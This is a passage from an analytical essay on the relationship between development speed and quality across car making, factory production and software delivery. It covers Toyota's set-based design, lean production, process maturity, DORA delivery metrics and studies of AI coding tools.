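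Ward and colleagues call this set-based concurrent engineering. In the usual approach, a team quickly picks one design and modifies it until it works. In the set-based approach, each group develops several alternatives, learns which ones are compatible with the other groups' alternatives, and gradually drops the rest. The team settles on a design later, but it finds conflicts early, before anyone has committed to a design. Sobek and colleagues argue that the usual approach works well unless the team starts from the wrong design, in which case it can spend a long time refining something that will never be very good.

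Developing several designs at once takes extra work but can save time. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each design has a 50% chance of being compatible with the rest of the car, and finding out takes 12 weeks. A team that tries one design at a time needs two rounds on average, or 24 weeks. If a team develops three independent designs at once, the chance that all three fail in a given round is one in eight, so it needs 8/7 rounds on average, or just under 14 weeks.

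The faster team develops more designs, about 3.4 on average compared with 2. So far this is Scherer's trade-off, in which parallel work buys time with money. But a failed round may also force other departments to redo work. Let R be the cost of that rework, measured in units of the effort needed to develop one design. The first team has one failed round on average and the second has 1/7 of one, so their total efforts are

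One design at a time: 2 + R

Three designs at once: 24/7 + R/7

The second total is smaller when R exceeds 5/3, so exploring three alternatives takes less time and less effort if each failure causes more than about 1.7 designs' worth of rework elsewhere. The team will also sometimes have two or three workable designs and can choose the best. If alternatives take a lot of effort to develop or failures cause little rework, the usual trade-off still applies.

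Ford and Sobek (2003), in *Modeling Real Options to Switch Among Alternatives in Product Development*, built a much fuller simulation of Toyota's process. They treat each alternative as an option that the company pays to keep open so it can switch later. Like the calculation above, their simulation can show that deciding late could give Toyota an advantage, but not how much of Toyota's speed came from doing so.

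The evidence that Toyota worked this way comes from interviews. Ward and colleagues spoke to people at fifteen suppliers, and to senior managers and about fifteen line engineers at Toyota. The people they interviewed at other car makers were generally less senior, and they held only slightly more interviews at all those companies combined than at Toyota. Toyota's engineers also disagreed about one central example, the ordering of castings for dies before the body's key dimensions were fixed. Some said they did not plan to do this and would do it only if the project was behind schedule. Some of the delay in fixing dimensions may therefore have been unplanned.

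After readers questioned whether Toyota behaved like this, Sobek and colleagues replied that the most striking examples, such as considering up to twenty styling alternatives, were extremes rather than averages. Ward and colleagues found the method prevalent at Toyota but not at other Japanese car makers, so it may help explain Toyota's performance but cannot explain why Japanese makers as a group were faster than Western ones.

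### What Clark measured

Of these methods, supplier involvement has the most direct statistical test. In 1989 Clark returned to the 29 projects of the 1980s and estimated how much of the Japanese advantage came from the share of engineering that the project team did itself. He calculated this share with the formula for A in the previous section, setting b at 0.7 for every region.

For cars of similar price, size class and number of body types, the Japanese projects used 2.28 million fewer hours than the others. When Clark also controlled for the in-house share, the difference fell to 1.52 million. He concluded that suppliers accounted for about a third of the Japanese advantage in hours and four to five months of the advantage in lead time.

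That conclusion overstates the role of suppliers, because the in-house share also depends on how many existing parts a project reuses. When Clark separated supplier involvement from parts reuse, reuse was clearly associated with fewer hours, but the result for suppliers was much weaker. Projects used about 360,000 fewer hours when suppliers engineered an extra 10% of a car's parts as new designs, with a standard error of about 260,000. Even that saving may appear only because the car maker's records leave out hours worked at its suppliers.

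The estimate for suppliers nearly triples, to about 980,000 hours, if the regression doesn't control for whether a project was Japanese. Clark took this to mean that the whole relationship matters, including early involvement and joint problem-solving, not just the amount of work suppliers do. The data are consistent with this, but they would look the same if Japanese companies were efficient for some other reason and happened to use suppliers heavily.

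A larger in-house share went with a longer planning stage, the part of lead time before top management approved the project. This held for both new parts and work kept from suppliers. From approval to launch, the in-house share had no clear effect, and the Japanese advantage was about nine months whether or not the analysis controlled for that share. Most work on prototypes and dies happens in this later stage, so these methods could account for the remaining advantage, but Clark did not measure their effects.

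He did not analyse the quality of the cars either. He mentions a preliminary finding that projects with more new parts had better designs. Since reusing parts saved time and hours of work, this suggests a trade-off. Capable suppliers could ease this trade-off by letting a company design more new parts without hiring many more engineers.

By the 1990s the statistical relationship between suppliers and hours had changed. Across the Japanese projects from 1980 to 1998, each additional percentage point of in-house design was associated with about 2% fewer hours, the opposite of what Clark's account predicts. Nobeoka and Fujimoto hypothesize that as projects became shorter, suppliers had to design major parts while the car's layout was still changing, and could no longer do so on their own. That would explain why so many of them moved into the car makers' offices, where their drawings may have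 counted as in-house work.

### Separately or only together?

Companies' choices suggest that some of the methods complement each other. Nine of the twelve Japanese projects in Clark's sample combined heavy use of suppliers with many new parts, while five of the six American ones had little of either. Such a pattern would be expected if capable suppliers make new parts more worthwhile. But companies might also have inherited both habits, so the pattern alone does not show that either method makes the other more effective.

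Nobeoka and Fujimoto's regressions come closer to showing an interaction. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of new parts was associated with about 23% more hours in the American projects and about 15% more in the European ones, but no significant increase in the Japanese ones. Something about the Japanese companies reduced the extra work that new parts required, as one would expect if they coordinated engineers better. The regression can't identify which of their methods was responsible.

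One method might depend on another. Fujimoto argues, for example, that overlapping the stages of development more requires more communication. A production engineer who starts before the design is complete saves time only if the designers keep her informed of changes. Otherwise she works from outdated information and has to start again. In the 1990s, American makers began production engineering earlier in each project, but Nobeoka and Fujimoto found that this had not shortened their projects. Some Japanese makers had less need to overlap the stages because their designers had learned the factory's requirements and had manuals that listed them.

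Companies did not need all of the Japanese methods, though. American carmakers shortened their projects and spent fewer hours on them in the early 1990s after adopting only some of the methods. Toyota itself did not use several practices that Western companies considered essential and were copying, including putting the project team in one place, and its computer-aided design systems were unremarkable.

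Some of the methods also look much easier to copy than others. A company can hang drawings on a wall and invite its production engineers within weeks. Widening engineers' jobs, or giving one manager responsibility for both engineering and the product concept, conflicts with how Western companies recruit and promote people. For Helper and Henderson (2014), the main puzzle of General Motors' decline is why the company seemed unable to adopt the management practices behind its Japanese rivals' better cars. Clark and colleagues noted in 1987 that a car design lasts for years but a development organisation may last for decades, and that changing its capabilities is costly. In terms of frontier theory, Western makers may have been able to adopt early reviews with the people they already had, while the broader jobs required them to move the frontier itself.

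## Quality and productivity in factories

A car maker finishes only a few development projects a year, but its factories build the same models thousands of times, so researchers can measure production more precisely than development. Factory results are relevant to development only because catching errors early avoids rework in both.

Speed also means something different in a factory. Most studies measure either labour hours per unit or productivity, which is output relative to inputs such as labour, materials and capital. Labour hours, like engineering hours, measure effort rather than elapsed time.

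### What defects cost

In 1943 Armand Feigenbaum's team at General Electric began reporting quality problems in dollars instead of percentages of defective parts. According to an article in Quality Digest, the original system covered four costs: preventing defects, inspecting products, dealing with defects inside the company, and dealing with defects that left it.

Joseph Juran's *Quality-Control Handbook* of 1951 called the avoidable costs of poor quality "gold in the mine". According to a book excerpt published by Simon & Schuster, these costs included scrap, repairs, extra inspection, discounts on imperfect goods, customer complaints, and the space and labour needed to compensate for defects. The excerpt also says Hewlett-Packard found that, like most American companies, it was wasting 20% to 30% of its output because of poor quality.

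Let p be what a firm spends on prevention and F(p) be everything it then spends on inspection, scrap, repair and warranty claims. Its total quality cost is p + F(p). Philip Crosby's slogan of 1979, "Quality is Free", is true whenever prevention saves more than it costs:

F(0) − F(p) > p

According to Barbara Rice's summary of the main schools of quality management, Juran aimed to minimise the total cost, whereas Crosby and W. Edwards Deming aimed for zero defects. That cost is lowest when one more dollar of prevention saves exactly one dollar elsewhere, and a firm may reach that point with some defects left.

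Crosby's condition can hold well beyond Juran's stopping point. In the constructed example of early checking, the first firm finished soonest with about 9 weeks of checking, but it could have checked for almost 30 weeks before the project took as long as it did with no checking, so checking was "free" over that whole range. Zero defects is the cheapest target only if the last few defects are cheap to prevent.

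According to Rice, Deming based his case for quality on productivity, with no emphasis on calculating quality costs. He argued that people and machines that spend less time on rework can produce more. Notes from a roundtable at the US General Accounting Office (1980) list the same idea among the features of Japanese management, where quality and productivity were "not seen as trade-offs".

David Garvin of Harvard Business School said in an interview with Flower (1990) that the cost of fixing a problem rises tenfold with each step along the chain of production. A typist who catches a mistake in a hospital bill loses a sheet of paper and ten seconds. If the bill goes out with the mistake, someone has to handle the complaint, enter the bill again and post it again, and the hospital waits longer for its money. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, and the true ratio must vary widely between products.

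Garvin applied the argument only to conformance quality. Making a car that meets its standards and seldom breaks down (quality "in Toyota terms") lowers costs, while adding luxury and extra features (quality "in Cadillac terms") raises them. So even if the quality specialists were right about defects, a better design might still cost more to make.

### Low inventories and stopping the line

Lean production, the system modelled on Toyota's, makes prevention part of the daily routine. It starts with low inventories, which reveal faults sooner. Suppose one machine makes parts for a second, which uses 100 an hour, and 1,000 parts are waiting between them. Each part then waits 10 hours on average. If the first machine slips out of adjustment and the fault becomes visible only at the second, nobody notices for 10 hours, and by then the first machine has made 1,000 bad parts. If only 100 parts are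 waiting, workers notice the fault after one hour, when the first machine has made 100 bad parts.

Cutting in-process inventory shortens the calendar time production takes and exposes defects sooner. Womack writes in *The Lean Difference* that the best Japanese car firms of the early 1980s had one-tenth of their Western rivals' in-process inventories, and often much less. At equal output, one-tenth of the inventory would mean one-tenth of the waiting time.

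Smaller inventories also make a plant fragile, because a fault at one station soon leaves the next without work. Toyota went further and allowed workers to stop the line when they saw a problem. Whether this sacrifices speed for quality depends on what happens during the stop.

In an invented example, 200 people on an assembly line build 400 cars a day. A badly shaped clip causes a leak in one car in 20, and each leak takes half an hour to repair at the end of the line, so the repairs use 10 hours of labour a day. Stopping the line for 15 minutes to find and replace the clip idles all 200 people and loses 50 hours of labour, which the plant recovers in five days by avoiding repairs. If only one stop in five uncovers the cause, the plant needs five stops on average and takes 25 days to recover the 250 hours lost. If workers restart the line each time without looking for the cause, the plant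 never recovers the lost hours.

Holding low inventories and removing the causes of faults are complements in the strict sense. The less inventory a plant holds, the more a recurring fault disrupts it, and the more the plant gains by eliminating the fault permanently. A manager who cuts inventories without removing the causes of faults may simply get more stoppages.

The example also shows where the analogy with development is weak. The clip causes 20 leaks every day, so removing the cause has a daily benefit, whereas a design error may occur only once in a project. Front-loading still helps with that one error, but the team won't benefit from having removed its cause until the next project.

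### Air conditioners

In 1981 and 1982 Garvin visited almost all the American plants that made room air conditioners, as well as plants in Japan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market* reported his results in August 1983. The American makers had a median of 63.5 defects per 100 units on the assembly line, and the Japanese makers had less than one. The Japanese rate of service calls in the first year of warranty was almost 17 times better than the American average.

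Garvin found similar assembly-line layouts in Japanese and American plants and attributed the gap to "doing the little things right". Japanese plants reviewed their defect data daily, while the best American company did so ten times a month. Reports of faults from customers' homes took a week to a month to reach a Japanese factory and a month to a year to reach an American one. Supervisors at most Japanese plants believed quality came first, while most of their American counterparts said the production schedule came first.

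American makers disputed the comparison. Irwin Hersh of Emerson Quiet Kool said that companies defined defects differently and that Emerson counted dots of paint and crooked labels. This could account for part of the gap in assembly-line defects, but it hardly explains the gap in service calls, since few customers request repairs for cosmetic flaws. Hersh also said that Emerson had cut its defects from 70 to about 50 per 100 units in a couple of years, which suggests that the American plants still had easy improvements left.

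Inspection alone did not produce the Japanese results. Garvin told Flower that the length of production runs and the handling of layoffs made a big difference to quality, but that exhaustive testing did not guarantee high quality, although everyone expected it to. The defect and service figures cover only quality, so they cannot show whether the Japanese plants also needed less labour.

### Car assembly plants

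The International Assembly Plant Study measured both quality and productivity. Its first round, in 1989, was part of the MIT research programme behind *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), the book by Womack and two colleagues that made lean production famous. According to Womack, the programme found that the best firms, all of them Japanese, needed half the hours of factory work and had half to one-third of the defects.

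The researchers counted only the hours spent on a standard set of activities common to virtually all the plants, because a plant that made more of its own components would otherwise have looked inefficient. They also adjusted for differences between the cars. The defect data come from a survey in which American buyers described problems with their cars after about four months. In *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study*, MacDuffie and Pil included faults that an assembly plant can cause, such as scratched paint, water leaks and badly fitting panels, and left out engine and transmission faults.

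| Plants | Hours per vehicle, 1989 | Hours per vehicle, 1993–94 | Defects per 100 vehicles, 1989 | Defects per 100 vehicles, 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 16.8 | 16.2 | 63 | 55 |
| US-owned, in North America | 24.9 | 21.7 | 86 | 63 |
| In Europe | 36.9 | 25.3 | 91 | 61 |

In 1989 the region that took the fewest hours to build a car also had the fewest defects, and the region that took the most hours had the most defects. Over the next five years American and European plants improved on both measures. The European figures understate the region's defects, though, because they cover only plants that sold cars in the United States, and those plants made mainly luxury models.

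Plants in Japan built the most complex mix of models with the fewest hours, although by Skinner's reasoning product variety should have put them at a disadvantage. Most American plants concentrated on a single model.

National culture or location cannot be the main explanation, because plants within each region differed so much. The best plant in Japan was twice as productive as the worst, and the worst had five times as many defects as the best. Many American and European plants matched or beat mediocre Japanese ones. Japanese-owned plants in North America cut their hours by 18.7% between the two rounds and their defects from 68 to 56 per 100 cars, which almost matched plants in Japan. But these factories were new and had started with very little product variety, so they avoided some of the difficulties of converting an old plant.

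Two gaps limit these results as evidence that productivity and quality are complements. MacDuffie and Pil report how widely hours and defects ranged within each region, but not whether the same plants did well on both. They also knew of plants that had improved quality mainly by spending more on inspection and repair after assembly, while others had learned to build the car correctly the first time. A survey of buyers can't show which method a plant used. MacDuffie and Pil expected the plants that relied on inspection to have higher costs and improve less in the long run, but they did not test this.

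The plants in newly industrialising countries show that productivity can rise while quality falls. Among those that took part in both rounds, hours per vehicle fell by 13.9%. Defects in the wider group rose from 68 to 76 per 100 cars, though that comparison is based on only four plants in 1989 and six in 1993–94. MacDuffie and Pil mainly blame labour conflict in Korea and a surge in domestic demand, which had made volume more important. Evidently, managers can still increase volume at the expense of quality when volume matters enough to them.

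### Does a plant need the whole system?

Womack argued that isolated techniques fail in a firm without the philosophy and organisation to support them, and that improving only parts of the system is a waste of time. Kolesar (1995) similarly observed in *Partial Quality Management* that statistical control charts and quality circles (small groups of workers who meet to solve problems) had yielded little benefit on their own. Both accounts fit Milgrom and Roberts's theory that practices can make each other more effective.

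Womack's own examples suggest a weaker conclusion, that plants starting far below their performance frontier can cut both hours and defects with only part of the system. Ford at first made little attempt to introduce formal work groups or elaborate problem-solving methods. It worked on the quality of its suppliers' parts and moved many support tasks to production workers, and its factories still became slightly more productive than the Japanese average. MacDuffie and Pil also believed that many of the American gains came from streamlining fairly traditional practices. But they doubted that American makers could improve much further without changing how people worked, so the rest of the system may matter more as plants approach the best Japanese ones.

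### A randomised trial in India

Defects can fall sharply after a factory adopts lean production, but lean production may not be the only cause. In slides on Indian textile firms, Verhoogen (2017) quotes a passage according to which many American car plants cut defects by more than 90% after adopting it. A plant that adopts lean production may also get new managers, new machines or a new model at about the same time, and better-run firms may be more likely to adopt it.

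Bloom, Eifert and colleagues avoided these problems in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) by randomly choosing which firms would receive help. They worked with 17 textile firms around Mumbai that had 28 plants. These were large companies, averaging about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales (J-PAL, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*). Their factories were often dirty and disorganised, and many yarn stores had no formal system. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that 19% of factory workers checked and mended cloth.

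Consultants first spent about 15 days at each plant, evaluating its practices, setting up measurements of output, quality, inventory and energy use, and recommending changes. Only the 11 firms in the treatment group then received four months of free help, at about 15 days a month per plant, to introduce 38 practices that were standard in American, European and Japanese factories. For example, workers were to keep the floor tidy and maintain machines routinely, and managers were to record defects by type, review the records daily and set up performance pay. Afterwards, both groups received light advice in return for their data.

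Defects fell by roughly 50% in the treated plants, and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by 16.6% within the first year. The estimated gain in profit was about $325,000 per plant per year. Over the next three years, the treated firms opened more new plants than the comparison firms.

Better quality could have raised productivity by reducing the work of checking and mending. If that work had shrunk in proportion to the defects, halving the defects would have freed 9.5% of the workforce. The real saving was probably smaller, because someone still has to check good cloth. Productivity also grew by more than output, which implies that the plants used fewer inputs, about 6% fewer if both figures are accurate. This is consistent with J-PAL's report that inventory management also improved.

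Random assignment makes the trial much better causal evidence than the comparisons of car plants. The control plants also received a diagnosis and some advice, so the trial may understate what the practices achieved. However, it covered only 17 firms and tested all 38 practices as a package. Machines broke down less often and workers with incentive pay turned up more reliably, so output would probably have risen somewhat even if the cloth had been no better. The trial shows that this set of practices improved both quality and productivity, but not how much of the productivity gain came from better quality.

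These firms were also far from the frontier. Average productivity in India was about 40% of the American level, and the practices were already routine elsewhere. A firm that measures its defects for the first time should expect to gain more than one that has measured them for decades.

J-PAL suggests that the firms had not already adopted the practices, despite the large gains, mainly because they lacked information, though it calls this explanation speculative. Managers had heard of measuring defects, machine downtime and inventory, but apparently did not expect it to raise profits. Many had never heard of less common practices such as daily factory meetings or standard operating procedures.

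Firms that had learned the practices did not keep all of them, so lack of information was not the only constraint. For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years after the trial and found that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, although they still used many more than the comparison plants. Turnover among managers and a shortage of directors' time were two of the most common explanations. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm, but few had spread between firms. Prevention may save more money than it costs and still fail because it requires attention from people who have little to spare.

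### Should quality come first?

In 1990 Kasra Ferdows and Arnoud De Meyer proposed that manufacturers should build quality first and speed later. They compared a company's capabilities to a cone of sand with quality at the base. The cone can grow taller only if its base keeps getting wider, so by this analogy a company must keep improving quality to support gains in speed.

The sand cone model claims that capabilities can accumulate instead of displacing each other, and that they last only if a company builds them in a particular order. Rosenzweig and Easton's 2010 meta-analysis, which found no apparent trade-offs, supports the first claim. It has little bearing on the second, because a plant that now has several capabilities could have built them in any order. The result would also look the same if well-managed plants were better at everything.

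Testing whether quality must improve before speed requires following plants over time. The Assembly Plant Study allows only a rough check because it has two rounds and reports regional averages. American and European plants reduced both their hours and their defects over the same five years, so it is unclear from the averages which improved first. The newer producers reduced their hours while their quality got worse, which contradicts a strict reading of the model. Ferdows and De Meyer could reply that such gains will not last, and two rounds are too few to test that. The Indian trial can't test the order either, because the consultants introduced the quality practices and the others together. A proper test would randomly assign plants to work on either quality or speed first.

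The order probably depends on how a plant plans to get faster. A plant that plans to cut inventories has good reason to reduce defects first, because each bad part will otherwise stop the line. A plant that buys a faster machine or adds a shift doesn't need to. Maani (1989), in *Productivity and Profitability through Quality*, likewise concluded that the relationship between quality and productivity depends on the situation.

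## Software teams that deliver faster with fewer failures

Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so nearly all the work in software is development. Software firms also keep dated records of changes and defects, so researchers can follow one organisation through many projects, whereas the car surveys compared companies on one or two projects each.

*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) used such records to study 30 products of one large information technology firm. It examined whether a more disciplined way of working saves more time than it takes.

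### Thirty products from one firm

The products came from a division that wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a materials-planning system between 1984 and 1996. An earlier version of the study, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), reports that the division worked hard to improve its process in those years.

Process maturity is the degree to which an organisation has defined, measured and improved how it works. The researchers rated it on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. At level 1, each project improvises. At level 2, the organisation plans and tracks its projects, and at level 3 it uses a standard process across them. At level 4, managers measure how well the process works, and at level 5 they use those measurements to keep improving it. Curtis,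 one of the model's creators, traced its principles to Deming, Juran and Crosby, so the study also tests whether the factory argument about quality holds for software.

Leaving out the error terms, the researchers estimated three equations:

ln(Quality) = a₀ + a₁·ln(Maturity) + a₂·ln(Size) + a₃·ln(Complexity)

ln(Time) = b₀ + b₁·ln(Quality) + b₂·ln(Maturity) + b₃·ln(Size) + b₄·ln(Ambiguity)

ln(Effort) = c₀ + c₁·ln(Quality) + c₂·ln(Maturity) + c₃·ln(Size) + c₄·ln(Ambiguity)

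Quality here means conformance quality. Time is the calendar time of development, which software researchers call cycle time, and effort corresponds to engineering hours. Ambiguity is how unclear the customer's requirements were. Because every variable is in logarithms, each coefficient gives the percentage change in the outcome when its variable rises by 1%.

Maturity affects effort in two opposite ways. Planning, inspections and documentation take working time, which c₂ measures. But a mature process also leaves fewer defects to rework, and a₁·c₁ measures that saving. The total effect of maturity on effort is therefore c₂ + a₁·c₁. The same reasoning applies to time.

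In the 1998 version, a 1% improvement in quality was associated with 0.45% less time and 0.61% less effort. Agrawal and Chari's *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* quotes a later estimate by Harter's team, in which 1% more maturity was associated with 1.589% higher quality. Multiplying these figures implies that 1% more maturity saves about 0.72% of the time and 0.97% of the effort by reducing defects. A 1% increase in maturity would then reduce total effort if it directly adds less than about 0.97%. That threshold is approximate because it combines two versions of the analysis.

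Harter and colleagues found that process maturity itself added effort, but the resulting improvement in quality saved more than that, so projects took less time and effort overall.

The savings were even larger outside the development team. The 1998 version examined nine kinds of support work and found that higher quality was associated with lower costs in seven of them. For example, senior managers, whose time is expensive, spent less of it dealing with errors. A study that counted only developers' hours would leave out these savings.

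Maturity also seemed to reduce the defects customers found in their own tests, mainly by reducing the defects developers found earlier. The researchers inferred that a firm cannot add quality to a product by testing it at the end, which fits what Garvin found in air-conditioner plants.

All the products came from one division, so differences between companies or countries cannot explain these results. But process maturity rose over twelve years, and the equations do not control for the year. Programmers presumably got to know the system better over that period, and their computers and tools improved. These changes could have reduced both defects and development time even if process maturity had no effect.

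A second weakness is that complexity appears in the equation for quality but not in those for time and effort. Complicated software probably has more defects and also takes longer to write, even if nobody makes a mistake. Some of the apparent benefit of quality could therefore come from the product being easier to build. The researchers repeated the analysis with two-stage least squares, a method meant to remove this kind of bias, and got similar results. But in the equations as written, complexity is the only variable the method can use to remove the bias, and this works only if complexity slows development solely by causing defects.

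Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) found that more mature development processes reduced severe defects as well as trivial ones. The effect on severe defects was smaller when the requirements were ambiguous.

### Results from other firms

Companies themselves have reported larger gains. Agrawal and Chari cite figures from a Motorola software unit whose defects fell from 890 to 126 per million lines of code (in assembly-language equivalents) when it rose from level 2 to level 5. Motorola also reported that projects at level 5 were about eight times as fast as those at level 1. McConnell's *From Anarchy to Optimizing* cites Hughes Aircraft, which was saving $2 million a year after a one-time investment of $400,000 in the process of a 500-person staff. Firms that spent the money and gained nothing had less reason to publish, so we can't infer a typical return from these cases.

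Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four organisations that had all reached level 5. Among other factors, they measured schedule pressure, the percentage by which managers had cut the team's estimate of how long the project would take. Software size was the only factor that significantly affected effort, time and defects, whereas trade-off theory predicts that schedule pressure also increases defects.

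This could mean that mature organisations can work under some pressure without lowering quality. The evidence is weak, though, because the model's defect predictions were off by about 49% on average, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 37 projects. All the projects were at level 5, so the comparison cannot show how less mature teams would have coped.

### Frequent releases and few failures

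The DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme, now part of Google, has surveyed software professionals about delivery for more than a decade. DevOps is the practice of having the same teams write software and keep it running.

DORA's surveys cover four measures. Deployment frequency (how often a team releases changes to users) and lead time for changes (how long finished code takes to reach them) describe throughput. Change failure rate (the share of releases that cause a failure) and time to restore (how long the team needs to recover from one) describe stability. In 2025, DORA officially added a fifth measure, the rework rate, which covers unplanned releases that a team makes to fix a problem.

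Lead time for changes is a much narrower measure than the lead time of a car. It starts after a programmer has written the code, so it excludes the concept and most of the design. A team could release every change within an hour and still take three years to build a product people want.

For years DORA used cluster analysis to group teams with similar answers, and labelled the groups low, medium, high and elite. Its best-known claim is that elite teams could release hundreds of times a day and still have lower failure rates than their peers. According to *DORA 2025 Faster, but Are We Any Better* (2025), a trade press article, this result overturned the old belief that faster work is sloppier.

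DORA credits practices such as making small changes, automating tests and recovering quickly. Automated tests are a form of front-loading because they can reveal an error within minutes of a change, while the programmer still remembers what she wrote. Manual testing at the end of a project may reveal the error months later.

A made-up example shows how small changes help. Two teams each finish 50 changes a week, and each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure. One team releases all its changes together on Friday, and the other releases each one when it is ready.

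| | Weekly release | Release after every change |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty changes per week | 1 | 1 |
| Releases per week | 1 | 50 |
| Share of releases that fail | 64% | 2% |
| Average number of failed releases per week | 0.64 | 1 |
| Changes to search for the cause of a failure | 50 | 1 |

The second team delivers its changes about half a week sooner on average. It also restores service faster after a failure, because it knows at once which change caused it and can withdraw that change while leaving the other 49 in place.

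But the two teams write equally faulty code. Their change failure rates are 64% and 2% only because the rate is a share of releases, and the second team spreads the same faults over more releases. Some of the association that DORA found between frequent releases and low failure rates could therefore come from how the rate is calculated. A fairer comparison would count failures per change, or hours of disruption for users.

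Quick recovery makes fast releases safer. If a software team can undo a bad change in five minutes, it loses little by releasing early. The easier recovery is, the more a team gains from releasing quickly, so ease of recovery and release speed are complements in the strict sense. Car makers in the 1980s could not recover this way, because they had to recall cars if they discovered faulty brakes after launch.

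### Doubts about the surveys

DORA's figures come mostly from what people report about their own teams. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. A respondent who is proud of their team may give flattering answers about both its speed and its failures, which would make speed and stability look correlated even if they were not.

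Respondents can also report only the failures they know about. A team with poor monitoring may think its releases rarely fail, while a careful team finds and counts even small faults. This bias could go in either direction. It hides part of the careful teams' advantage if they are also the fast ones, but it makes any fast team that does not look for its failures seem more reliable than it is.

The groups have also changed. Cluster analysis compares teams with others in the same survey, so a team could fall out of the elite group without getting any slower. In 2025 DORA dropped the four tiers. It now has seven archetypes, such as "The Legacy Bottleneck", based on eight measures that include burnout and friction, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. The new groups may describe teams better, but they don't correspond to the old ones, so it's hard to tell whether the elite pattern has persisted.

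Even with perfect data, a survey that compares teams at one moment can't show whether some teams do better because of their practices or because they have better programmers. The best evidence would come from a change that made teams faster for reasons unrelated to how much they care about quality.

### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools come close to being such a change, because they speed up coding without necessarily improving how anyone checks the code. If speed itself makes software more stable, teams that adopted the tools should have fewer failures. If good practices produce both speed and stability, speed from another source should leave the failure rate unchanged or raise it.

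DORA's 2024 survey found that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to *DORA's Middle Is Collapsing. AI Is the Accelerant*. RedMonk hypothesized at the time that the industry had sped up a step that was not the bottleneck.

By 2025, greater AI adoption had become associated with higher throughput, but it was still associated with greater instability (RedMonk, 2025). Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. He expects stability to catch up as the technology matures, but the survey data are not yet enough to confirm this.

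DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an amplifier of both the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. On this view, good practices and AI tools are complements in the strict sense. Records from CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, fit this description. In *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, Powell and Schmitt (2026) analysed more than 28 million automated runs and found that average throughput had risen by 59%, with almost all of the gain going to the top teams. These records avoid the problem of self-reports, but CircleCI has an interest in finding that customers need help with releases.

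Figures from a 2026 DORA report on the return on investment in AI are harder to interpret. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), reports them as showing that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code. If both figures were averages for the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, which contradicts the rise in output, so the figures probably describe different samples.

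The same post says that the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. A team that also doubled its releases would have 2.4 times as many failures as before.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests they merged into the main code. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

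| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Developers adopted the tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The effect's size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. The average gain after adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

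The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human reviewers checked more code than before but could not keep up. Based on the company's figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total roughly tripled.

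AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer from first commit to completion than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They were also larger on average, whereas DORA recommends small changes. A project might still finish sooner because developers submitted more changes each month, but He and colleagues did not measure how long whole projects took.

There was no visible collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Yet bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and it is unclear from the data whether developers were clearing old defects or repairing new ones. The measures also miss service incidents, code that will be hard to maintain, and defects that nobody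 has reversed or fixed. Such defects may be more likely to go unnoticed because fewer people were reading the code.

### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because by the time of adoption, many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

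Using all three generations of coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, was associated with 180% more commits (individual recorded changes to the code), but developers worked on only 50% more projects and the number of releases rose by only 30%. The gap was wider for agents that work alongside a developer, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by assuming that each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human work. With equal weights for the two inputs, an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of a stage is

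Y = [½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where X is the code that arrives and H is the human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y by only 21%. If a second stage works the same way, its output rises by about 9%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the first stage's output by no more than 26%, while doubling both inputs would double it.

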